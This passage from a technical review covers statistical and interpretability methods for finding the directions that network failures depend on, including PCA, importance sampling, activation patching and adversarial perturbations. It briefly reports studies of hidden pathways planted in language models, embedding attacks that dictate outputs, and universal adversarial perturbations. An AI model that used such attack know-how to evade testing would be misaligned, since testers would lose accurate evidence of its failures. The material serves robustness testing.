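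C = average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ,

where m is their mean, and ranks the eigenvectors of C from largest variance to smallest. Researchers usually keep the first few. That is the right way to test the concentration claim, since points near a subspace vary little outside it.

Principal component analysis of the failures can give exactly the wrong answer for the dependence claim. In the threshold example, failing points have a variance of 0.07 along w and 1 along every other direction, so w ranks last of 1,000. Keeping only the top ten components would discard w, the only direction that failure depends on. The leading components are sampling noise. With 2,000 failures, the largest sample variance would be about 2.9, although no direction has a true variance above 1.

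Subtracting the mean also removes the failures' average position along w, which is the best clue to that direction. If the tester instead pools equal numbers of passes and failures, the gap between the two groups raises the variance along w to 3.2, and PCA ranks w first. In real activations, though, differences in topic or length may produce more variance than this gap.

The tester could look for the smallest variance instead of the largest, but that takes more data. Statisticians study the problem with the *spiked covariance model*, in which one direction has variance λ and all others have variance 1. For λ above 1, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical result for large d and n, where d is the dimension and n the number of samples. If λ is above 1 + √(d/n), the leading sample eigenvector is partly aligned with the true direction,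 and its squared cosine approaches

(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)), with γ = d/n.

The cosine tends to zero unless the extra variance exceeds a threshold, known as the BBP transition. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits its discovery to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, after whom it is named. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, where the threshold is 0.71. An extra variance of 1.5 produces an eigenvalue that stands apart from the rest, while 0.5 does not.

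For a direction with unusually small variance, the corresponding threshold is 1 − √(d/n), which *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) uses when there are more samples than dimensions. With λ = 0.07 and d = 1,000, the tester needs about 1,160 failures before the direction of least variance has any systematic relation to w. The difference of means has no such threshold. The same formula for the squared cosine gives this comparison:

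| Failures | Cosine with w, difference of means | Cosine with w, direction of least variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | Undefined (many directions have zero sample variance) |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | Near 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The useful eigenvectors are in fact those whose variance differs most from 1 in either direction. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2021), in *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension*, proved this for Gaussian approximations of the failure distribution that may change the variance along only a few directions. The best choice is to rank the eigenvectors by

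ℓ(λ) = λ − 1 − ln λ,

which is zero at λ = 1 and rises on both sides. A variance of 0.07 scores 1.72, the same as a variance of about 4.1.

El Masri and colleagues tested the idea on the same threshold example in 100 dimensions, using 500 failures to build a distribution for importance sampling. With the full estimated covariance matrix, the estimated failure probability was 26 percent too low on average, and its standard deviation was 90 percent of the true value. Changing the variance only along the smallest eigenvector cut the standard deviation to 5.1 percent, and using the direction of the mean cut it to 3.7 percent. They suggest that the mean did better because it has only 100 entries to estimate, against roughly 5,000 for the covariance matrix. They did not count the random draws needed to obtain the failures, about 370,000 at this failure probability.

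Variance is more useful when failures are symmetric or have several causes. The table shows the results of both approaches on three failure rules in 1,000 dimensions, including the earlier variant with 50 separate triggers.

| A point fails when | Shift in the mean | Variance of failing points | Found from the mean | Found from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w·x is above 3 | 3.28 along w | 0.07 along w | w | w, ranked last |
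| w·x is above 3 or below −3 | None | 10.8 along w | Nothing | w, ranked first |
| Any of 50 coordinates is above 4 | 0.60 along their sum | 1.34 in 49 directions | The sum of the 50 | The other 49 |

In the symmetric case, about ten failures are enough to pass the detection threshold. With 50 triggers, finding the 49 extra directions takes nearly 9,000 failures, and even estimating the mean to the same accuracy takes about 30 times as many as in the first case. *A selective review of sufficient dimension reduction for multivariate response regression* (2022) lists several relatives of sliced inverse regression. One of them, *sliced average variance estimation*, systematically compares the variance in each direction with 1, using the eigenvectors of the average of (I − Cₕ)², where Cₕ is the covariance of the whitened points in slice h.

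Failure can also change the shape of a distribution without changing its mean or variance. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, allow for this by estimating the whole density of the failing points and comparing it with the reference density. Their method divides responsibility for failure among the input variables and needs only failing points, an estimate of the failure probability and the reference density. In a 30-dimensional test, its intermediate quantities stabilized after 5,000 to 6,000 failures. But the method ranks the original variables and does not look for new directions. If w points equally along all 1,000 axes, every variable gets the same small share, and the shares do not reveal that a single direction determines failure.

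### When there are too few failures to start from

*Adaptive sampling* can supply the missing failures by treating near-failures as temporary substitutes. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2021), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, combine this with a one-dimensional projection onto the mean:

1. Draw N points from the current Gaussian, which at the start is the reference distribution.
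2. Take the 10 percent with the lowest margins as provisional failures.
3. Compute their mean m, weighting each point by its reference density divided by its sampling density.
4. Compute their weighted variance v along m. The next Gaussian has mean m, variance v along m and variance 1 in every other direction.
5. Repeat until at least 10 percent of the points are real failures, then use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability.

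In 1,000 dimensions, this means estimating only 1,001 numbers per round. In the threshold example, if the estimate of w were perfect in every round, the cutoff for a provisional failure would be w·x = 1.28 in the first round, 2.28 in the second, and above 3 in the third. With 2,700 points per round, about 320 would fail in the last round, compared with about 4 if the same number were drawn from the reference distribution.

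El Masri and colleagues ran this example with a budget of about 8,000 margin evaluations. The standard method, which fits a full covariance matrix, gave estimates close to zero in 30 dimensions and did not finish in 100. The projection method had a relative error of 4.6 percent in 30 dimensions and 12.6 percent in 300. Smoothing the failure indicator reduced the error in 300 dimensions to 7.3 percent.

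They also tried a failure region shaped like a parabola, where a point fails if x₁ exceeds 3 + 3x₂². The mean of the failures lies along x₁, but their variance shrinks even more along x₂, a direction the projection ignores. The smoothed version still had a relative error of 11 percent in 100 dimensions and 29 percent in 300. When they made the parabola narrower, replacing 3x₂² with 25x₂², the basic projection method stopped converging. The method also assumes a single failure region, because failures in two opposite regions may have a mean of zero, which gives no direction.

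Pass/fail labels are not enough for step 2, because the sampler must identify which passing points came closest to failing. A margin helps only if it falls gradually as inputs approach failure. The hidden-phrase triggers in ContextBench gave no such gradual signal, so adaptive sampling would have no near-failures to follow.

### Estimating gradients from margins

A tester who can see margins but not gradients can also fit a smooth function to the margins and differentiate it. Breaz and colleagues fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that interpolates between sampled values, and compute an active subspace from its gradients. Their new step is to rotate the coordinates to align with this estimate, fit the model again and repeat. Repeating this requires no new margin evaluations.

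They compared this with other gradient-free methods on ten test problems, using five evaluations per input dimension. The error in the table is zero for a perfect estimate. For a single direction, it is the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, so an error of 0.14 means about 8 degrees and 0.84 means about 57 degrees. SAAS is an existing method that also accounts for the model's uncertainty.

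| Problem | Dimensions | True directions | SAAS | Single fit | Repeated fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function | 25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Quadratic function | 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Quadratic function | 100 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Elliptic equation | 100 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| HIV model | 27 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Aircraft wing | 50 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

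Repeated fits helped most where a single fit did badly, but two directions in 100 dimensions remained hard to recover. In a separate test of how well each method predicted the function's values, kernel dimension reduction and embedding learning, which search directly for the most predictive projection, did better than the repeated fits on the quadratic functions. Partial least squares did worse than the repeated fits on most of them. None of the problems had more than two important directions.

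To target failures, Breaz and colleagues put their estimated gradients into the iCEred algorithm of Uribe and colleagues. On the curved test problem in 100 dimensions, with a failure probability of 6.62 in a million, the combination used 978 evaluations on average and had a relative error of 18 percent. Sequential importance sampling, which does not reduce the dimension, used 24,000 evaluations and had an error of 34 percent. An older method, which searches for the most likely failing point and then samples around it, used 2,702 evaluations and had an error of 9 percent.

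The test on the 869-dimensional steel plate was less conclusive. The new method used 3,281 evaluations, and its estimates varied by only 9 percent between runs. But they averaged 3.5 in a hundred million, about a hundredth of the figure Uribe and colleagues reported. Breaz and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result and suspect a subtle difference between the simulators.

They also warn that the algorithm explores directions very little once it has discarded them. A single Gaussian can then fit one failure region and miss the others. If it fit only one of the 50 triggers, the estimate would typically be about a fiftieth of the true failure probability.

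## Which assumptions must hold, and how can they be tested?

An eigenvalue calculation returns directions for any data, whether or not failure depends on them. The example with a single threshold along w satisfies every assumption behind the methods described so far, but a trained network may violate any of them, and the output can still look normal.

### Curved boundaries and curved coordinates

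All the methods assume that each important coordinate is a weighted sum of the original numbers, though the boundary between success and failure may still curve. Suppose a point in 1,000 dimensions fails when the product of its first two coordinates exceeds 4.8, which happens with probability 0.0013. Failure depends on exactly two directions, which span the failure subspace. Half the failing points have large positive values in both coordinates and the other half have large negative values, so the failing points average to zero. As a result, the difference of means and logistic regression both fail to find either direction. The variance of the failing points reveals both, because it is about 12 along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal and about 0.5 along the diagonal where they are opposite.

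Suppose instead that a point fails when its length exceeds 33.76, where the typical length is 31.6. The failure probability is again about 0.0013, and failure again depends on a single number, but length is not a weighted sum of the coordinates. The gradient at each boundary point lies along the line to the origin, so the gradients cover all directions equally. H therefore has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, and no smaller set of directions stands out. The failing points average to zero and have the same variance, 1.15, in every direction.

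Curved coordinates would solve this problem, but if they can take any form, the dependence claim becomes trivial. The margin is itself a function of the input, and its sign determines failure, so every failure set depends on a single curved coordinate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a related result by Sutter and colleagues about explanations of networks. If researchers may use any non-linear map to match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, a match no longer means anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that such methods can produce explanations even for networks with random weights. A non-linear claim therefore needs a restricted form, chosen in advance, such as the distance from the origin within a small subspace or the angle around a circle. It also needs to be tested on failures that weren't used to choose that form.

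### Many regions and slow decay

The variant with 50 separate triggers has linear coordinates, but too many. Separate failure regions can also cause problems in low dimensions. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, give a two-dimensional example in which a point fails when x₂ exceeds 5 − 0.7(x₁ − 0.1)². With standard Gaussian inputs, the failures cluster near x₁ = −2.4 and x₁ = 2.6. The left cluster holds about 63 percent of the failure probability, so a sampler that found only that cluster would miss more than a third of the total.

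The eigenvalues of H must also fall quickly enough for a few directions to account for most of their sum. A plot of them can be misleading. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, the first is a thousand times the last, so the decline looks steep. But the first ten make up only 39 percent of the sum, and reaching 90 percent takes about 475. The tolerance of 0.01 that Uribe and colleagues use would keep about 980 of the 1,000 directions.

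Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) start from the opposite assumption in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*. They design a sampler for problems where the margin is sensitive to every input, and state that this property rules out dimension reduction. Taken literally, that goes too far, because when w points equally along all 1,000 axes, every input matters but one direction decides failure. Sensitivity to movement in every direction, including combinations of inputs, is what rules out reduction, as in the length example.

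### The reference distribution

The same network can have different failure subspaces on different input distributions. Suppose a point fails when w·x exceeds 3 or when v·x exceeds 6, where v is at a right angle to w. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, fewer than one failure in a million comes from v, so the failure subspace is effectively the line along w. If the standard deviation along v doubles, the two kinds of failure become equally common and the subspace needs two dimensions, even though the margin has not changed. A subspace fit on physics questions may therefore be incomplete for botany questions.

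Whitening does not guarantee that the inputs are Gaussian. Suppose the coordinate along v always equals the coordinate along w, multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, and each is Gaussian with unit variance, so whitening leaves them alone. But they are far from independent. If failure occurs when w·x exceeds 3, the failing points have a variance of 10.8 along v and only 0.07 along w. A method that looks for unusual variance will rank v first, although v plays no part in the failure rule. (Probability estimates that treat the two coordinates as independent can be wrong for the same reason.)

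Kinnear and DiazDelaO mention two stronger transformations from engineering. The Rosenblatt transformation requires the full joint distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for a language model's activations. The other uses the Nataf distribution, which approximates the joint distribution from each input's distribution and the correlations between inputs. Both transformations are nonlinear in general, so a flat subspace in the new coordinates may be a curved surface in the original ones.

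A more basic objection to the idea of a language model's failure set is that enough optimisation can make almost any model produce almost any output. A commenter on *eliciting bad contexts*, the post by Irving and colleagues, raised this objection and cited scaling results on embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. According to those results, an attacker who controls the embedding at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a success rate of one half. Choosing ordinary tokens gives an attacker less control, but the approach still works. If every output has some input that produces it, the shape of the failure set may reflect the power of the optimiser more than anything about the model.

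A reply in the same discussion concedes that this is a problem, but maintains that one can still meaningfully call a model unlikely to fall into sustained bad behaviour on inputs that nobody chose adversarially. This restriction works for failure subspaces because H and the difference of means are averages over the failure distribution, so inputs that only an optimiser would produce have almost no weight in them. Another suggestion is to search only among plausible inputs, as judged by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. That would exclude gibberish, but it does not specify how often each remaining prompt occurs, and a fluent prompt by a skilled attacker would still qualify. If attackers are among a model's real users, a realistic reference distribution has to include their prompts, and the subspace may grow as it did when the spread along v doubled.

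### Misleading gradients and missing failures

Gradient methods assume that the slope of the margin at a point says something about its behaviour further away. A small ripple is enough to break this assumption. Take the margin

g(x) = 3 − w·x + 0.01 sin(1000 v·x).

The ripple changes the margin by at most 0.01, and about 97 percent of failing points would fail whatever their coordinate along v. But the ripple's slope along v reaches 10, while the slope along w always has magnitude 1. The average squared slope along v is about 50, so H ranks v first, with an eigenvalue about 50 times that of w. Smoothing the failure indicator with s = 0.1 does not help, because it blurs the margin's value but leaves its gradient as steep as before. Averaging the gradient over a small neighbourhood of each point before computing H would remove the ripple.

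Kinnear and DiazDelaO list rapidly varying margins among the features that make adaptive samplers unreliable. A margin can also be too flat to guide a search, as with the hidden phrases in ContextBench.

Finally, the failures used for fitting must be representative of those testers have not seen. With 50 equally common triggers, a sample of 100 failures misses about seven triggers on average. More data solves this only if the new failures come from the same source as the missing ones. For example, a team that collects failures by asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions will learn little about its arithmetic mistakes, even with many more examples.

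### The redraw test

A direct test of the dependence claim is to keep a failing point's coordinates inside the proposed subspace, replace all the others with new random draws, and check whether the point still fails. If the claim is exactly true, the point will always still fail.

The redraw test averages the same fraction of failing points as the KL divergence from the gradient method, but without taking its logarithm. A true divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99 percent of points still fail.

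These are approximate results for the toy cases, all in 1,000 dimensions:

| A point fails when | Coordinates kept | Points that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| w·x is above 3 | Along w | 100% |
| w·x is above 3 | Along a direction with cosine 0.99 to w | 74% |
| w·x is above 3 | Along a direction with cosine 0.96 to w | 49% |
| w·x is above 3 | Along a direction with cosine 0.72 to w | 7% |
| w·x is above 3 | Along 500 random directions | 6% |
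| w·x is above 3 | Along one random direction | 0.14% |
| The product of two coordinates is above 4.8 | Both coordinates | 100% |
| The product of two coordinates is above 4.8 | Only their sum | 77% |
| Any of 50 coordinates is above 4 | 25 of the 50 | 50% |
| The length is above 33.76 | Any 500 coordinates | 7% |

The score can be low even when a single direction determines which inputs fail. With 100 failures, the difference of means reaches a cosine of 0.72 with that direction, and an estimate with that accuracy scores only 7 percent. A low score may therefore reflect a poor estimate rather than missing structure. If the score improves with more failures while the number of directions stays fixed, estimation error was the likely cause. With 50 triggers, by contrast, the score rises by two percentage points for each correct direction added.

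The random subspaces serve as a baseline. Any large enough subspace preserves some failures, so a score of 6 percent for a 500-dimensional candidate is not evidence of low-dimensional structure. Testers should draw the random subspaces in whitened coordinates. In raw activations, a few directions often hold much of the variance, and a random subspace may capture so little of it that almost any candidate would score higher.

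In a real network, there is no formula for drawing the other coordinates. The simplest substitute is to take them from the activation for a different prompt. This is a form of *activation patching*, in which researchers replace all or part of an activation in one run of a model with values from another run. The result is a natural activation only if the replaced coordinates are nearly independent of the ones kept. If the dependence is strong, the combined activation may be one that no prompt would produce, and its effect can be misleading. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method of searching for subspaces with little statistical dependence between them, and argues that activations from such subspaces can be combined more or less freely.

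### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how this can go wrong. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero, so the output depends on x only through the third.

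Suppose the input is 1, so the activation is (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from an input of 5, whose activation is (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number unchanged. The donor's coordinate along this direction is larger by 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. But the patch produced this output by changing the second number, which never changes in an ordinary run, based on a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output.

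Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model reads sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They applied it to the hidden units of one MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

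| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

A drop above 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, yet one direction within that layer seemed to account for nearly half the effect. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend working in the residual stream, which all the information at a token has to pass through, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

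Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third hidden number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching 5 into 1 along that direction gives 5, but only 1.8 after removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. The check would therefore reject the correct direction too. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial effect still matters, since three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

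Wu and colleagues are right that the check does not reliably define a false mechanism, but the lesson for failure subspaces does not depend on that definition. The patch changes the output, which supports the control claim. However, the activation (3, 2, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run of the toy network, so the patch is not evidence about what determines the output on natural inputs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often a search finds such shortcuts when they are known to exist. In four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, they planted hidden pathways that are inactive on every test prompt and so leave the models' behavior unchanged. They then ran distributed alignment search on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of pathway that produce visibly unusual neuron activity, 81 to 100 percent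 of the search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

The results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways, where standard patching methods relied on unusual neuron activity in at most 0.8 percent of cases for any model and task. But the detector misses most cases in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6 percent of these cases, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those in which individual neurons left their normal range. Checking that a patched activation lies close to natural ones is not a reliable alternative, since distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at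 identifying the wrong mechanism on the pronoun task.

In Pythia-6.9B, an unmodified model, Liu and Chen ran a search that excluded only the strongest principal component and the direction found by the ordinary search. The restricted search still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes showed unusual neuron activity. They take this as consistent with a genuine signal that extends beyond a few directions. The same exclusion would be a useful check on any proposed failure subspace, since equally good directions outside it would show that it is incomplete.

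### Effects larger than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' results, patching even the residual-stream direction they regard as genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Suppose the difference between two activations is (1, 0) and the gradient of the output is (1, 1). Patching the whole difference changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, because the patch also moves the activation along the second axis, where the two activations do not differ. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole difference has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction changes the output by 0.5.

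Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole activations at 18,221 places across six language models with up to a billion parameters. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of those places. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole activation.

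The two simplest estimates in the earlier sections do better. Summed over these places, excluding one task where the comparison does not apply, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. If the whole activation has no effect there, the learned effect is not evidence that the model uses that place.

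### Low-rank activations, layers and new kinds of failure

Failing activations, like failing photographs, can lie near a subspace just because all activations do. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured the effective rank of 10 million activations of each type from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Effective rank is a count of directions that gives less weight to those with little variation. It was about 60 percent of the available dimensions for the outputs of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Any set of failures among the attention outputs would therefore also be concentrated in fewer directions than are available.

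That artefact is real but small. Sixty percent of 4,096 dimensions is about 2,500, so it could not explain why failures occupied only ten. Other measures give much lower numbers. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the queries, keys and values inside the attention layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have a low stable rank throughout the model. *Stable rank* is the sum of the squared singular values of the activations, divided by the largest squared singular value. A single dominant direction can make it small. If one direction has variance 100 and the other 999 each have variance 1, the stable rank is only about 11, although the activations vary in all 1,000 directions. A fair test of the concentration claim compares failing activations with an equally large sample of passing ones, using the same measure at the same layer.

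Comparisons between layers need similar care, because H for a margin between two fixed tokens always has rank one at the final layer. Testing several layers can still show where the relevant information appears. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way for information about the position of the names. Patching a single learned direction produced the intended answer 11 percent of the time just before layer 8, 48 percent at that layer's attention output, and 69 percent just after the layer.

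A network with random weights provides another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a randomly initialised language model, BERT, whose activations still let a simple classifier predict the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. Computing H for the architecture under study with random weights would similarly show how much of a low rank comes from the architecture, for instance from having only ten possible labels.

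Even a subspace that passes all these tests may fit only the kinds of failure that testers already know. Suppose they fit it to failures from 40 of the 50 triggers. New failures from the same 40 triggers would score 100 percent on the redraw test, so a random split would suggest complete success. Failures from the other ten triggers would score about 0.16 percent, the ordinary failure rate. To detect this, testers have to leave out a whole category of failure, such as one topic, one type of attack or one image corruption, when they fit the subspace, and then run the redraw test on that category. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that testing on new examples alone does not expose an inflated effect either. On sentence templates held out of training, the effect of the learned directions for the two-name task still exceeded that of the whole activation in all 13 cases.

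## Do adversarial perturbations of images occupy only a few dimensions?

A search can find an adversarial perturbation for almost any image that a classifier gets right. Each successful perturbation is a little evidence for the control claim, applied to pixels instead of activations, but it does not show that failure depends on only a few directions or that failing images lie near a subspace. Published counts of "adversarial dimensions" range from 1 to more than 200, in large part because researchers counted different things.

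### Directions that fool the network on one image

One 2014 hypothesis was that adversarial examples sit in small, isolated pockets. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead looked for many perpendicular directions that all fool a network on the same image. Their count of these directions relies on a lemma about gradients.

Let J be the loss at an image and ∇J its gradient. Suppose that raising the loss by γ is enough to change the label, and that a perturbation may have length up to ε. To first order, a step of length ε along a unit vector r raises the loss by ε(r·∇J). The step therefore succeeds if the cosine of the angle between r and ∇J is at least

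α = γ / (ε|∇J|).

According to the lemma, the largest number of perpendicular directions that all meet this condition is 1/α², rounded down (or the number of pixel values, if that is smaller). The squared cosines between a vector and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k such directions require kα² ≤ 1. This limit can be reached because k perpendicular directions can be rotated together until ∇J makes the same angle with each, which makes every cosine 1/√k.

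The shortest successful step has length γ/|∇J|, so the number of directions is the square of the ratio of the budget to this length. A budget twice this length gives four directions, and a budget five times this length gives 25.

The threshold example shows that this implies little about dependence. There, a point with w·x = 0 is 3 units from the boundary. A budget of 15 is enough to reach the boundary along 25 mutually perpendicular directions, even though failure depends only on w·x. Each direction works only because its cosine with w is 0.2.

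Tramèr and colleagues applied the lemma to pairs of networks trained on the MNIST digits, allowing perturbations of size up to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They checked every direction by running the networks.

| Networks | Directions that fooled the first network | Directions that also fooled the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

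These are averages over images, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200 directions. Random combinations of these directions with length 5 fooled the first fully connected network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. A linear approximation predicts a rate near 100 percent if the combinations have positive weights, because mixing the directions brings the perturbation closer to the gradient. If the weights have random signs, it predicts only about 16 percent.

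The same researchers also tried a method that takes the curvature of the loss into account and looks for the best perturbation at right angles to those already found. It found only one direction per image, almost parallel to the gradient. Once they had excluded that direction, the best remaining perturbation did not make the network misclassify the image. This result is consistent with failure near each image depending on a single direction.

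The networks overlap because their decision boundaries lie close together. Along adversarial directions, the boundary of one fully connected network was 1.64 from the input on average, and the boundary of a second was 0.32 from the first. A step of length 5 overshoots both. Training the second network on adversarial examples, a defence called *adversarial training*, widened the gap only to 0.63.

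*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the number of dimensions. If the class scores are linear near an image, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is parallel to the difference between the gradients of two class scores. It therefore lies in the span of all the class-score gradients, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes, for example ten out of thousands. This limit applies to each image separately and does not imply a subspace that all images share, because the gradients differ from image to image. The gradients also change as a search moves away from the starting image, so a perturbation built up over many steps can leave the original span.

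Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, counted adversarial directions more strictly on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values each. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they searched for the nearest misclassified point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions.

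This count, unlike the lemma's, is relevant to the dependence claim. If failure depended on only r directions, the smallest perturbation that causes failure would always lie within their span, because moving outside the span makes the perturbation longer without affecting whether the network fails. A perfect search would therefore run out of directions after finding r of them. In the threshold example, it would find only w.

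Paiton and colleagues did not run out of adversarial directions on CIFAR-10. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly with each new direction, and they stopped at 50 because finding more would have taken too much computation. Their result suggests that failure near a typical image depends on at least 50 directions, though it doesn't measure the full dimension. Fifty also exceeds the first-order limit of ten, which implies that the boundary bends within the distances they searched.

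The main caveat is that the search is approximate. If it missed the nearest point by a wide angle, it would leave some usable directions in place and make the count too high. Limits on pixel values can have a similar effect. The first distances it found agree with earlier estimates, which makes a very large error less likely.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random combinations of the 50 directions for each image. They could use only combinations that stayed within the allowed pixel range, which was at least 40 percent of them for ordinary networks. The distance usually changed smoothly between directions, though in some places the boundary was much further away. These results are evidence against adversarial examples lying in isolated pockets. At the boundary points they examined, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away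 from it in others. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, and the training method affected both distance and curvature more than the architecture did.

### One perturbation for many images

The best-known evidence that different images share some adversarial directions comes from *universal perturbations*, single perturbations that change the label a network gives to most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one for each of several photograph classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, yet they fooled the networks on roughly 78 to 94 percent of new photographs.

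To explain this, they found the boundary point nearest to each of many photographs and computed the singular values of the boundary's *normals* (the directions at right angles to it) at those points. The singular values fell much faster than they would for random directions, so the normals were concentrated in relatively few dimensions. A random vector from the span of the 100 leading singular vectors fooled one network on about 38 percent of new photographs, compared with about 10 percent for a random vector of the same length from the whole pixel space.

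This calculation is similar to computing the matrix H in the gradient method, since gradients at the boundary are parallel to the normals. But H averages over failures drawn from a reference distribution, while these normals come from the boundary points nearest to correctly classified photographs. The fast decay gives the dependence claim only limited support across images, because a random vector from the 100-dimensional span left most photographs' labels unchanged.

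Cui and colleagues built universal perturbations from active subspaces. They repeatedly computed the leading active direction for images that the perturbation did not yet fool, and took a step along it in whichever sense changed more labels. The result is therefore a sum of several leading directions. With a maximum length of 10, it changed the labels of these shares of test images:

| Test images | Active subspace | Earlier universal method | Random vector |
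|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 98.0% | 91.3% | 3.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all 10 classes | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 84.5% | 57.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all 10 classes | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 92.1% | 84.3% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

The comparison with the earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is not quite fair, because Cui and colleagues stopped that method after ten rounds to save time. The random vectors are a more informative baseline. On CIFAR-100, a random vector of this length changes more than half the labels, and the special direction changes only 1.6 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the special direction changes 6 times as many labels as a random vector.

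Universal perturbations also transferred between networks. Cui and colleagues computed one for each of five CIFAR-10 networks and tested it on the other four, where it changed 54 to 88 percent of the labels.

An even simpler universal direction is the difference between the means of two classes. Tramèr and colleagues trained several models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then shifted each image by a length of 4 in this direction, towards the other class, which left the digits easy for a person to read. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 percent for a linear model, from 99 to 43 percent for a fully connected network, and from almost 100 to 76 percent for a convolutional one.

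These results are good evidence for the control claim in pixel space. They are stronger evidence than results from single images because one direction works for many images. But the variant with 50 separate triggers showed that such evidence does not settle the dependence claim.

Accurate models can also differ in the directions in which they are vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, a pattern that a quadratic model can use but a linear one cannot. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

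### Perturbations in random subspaces

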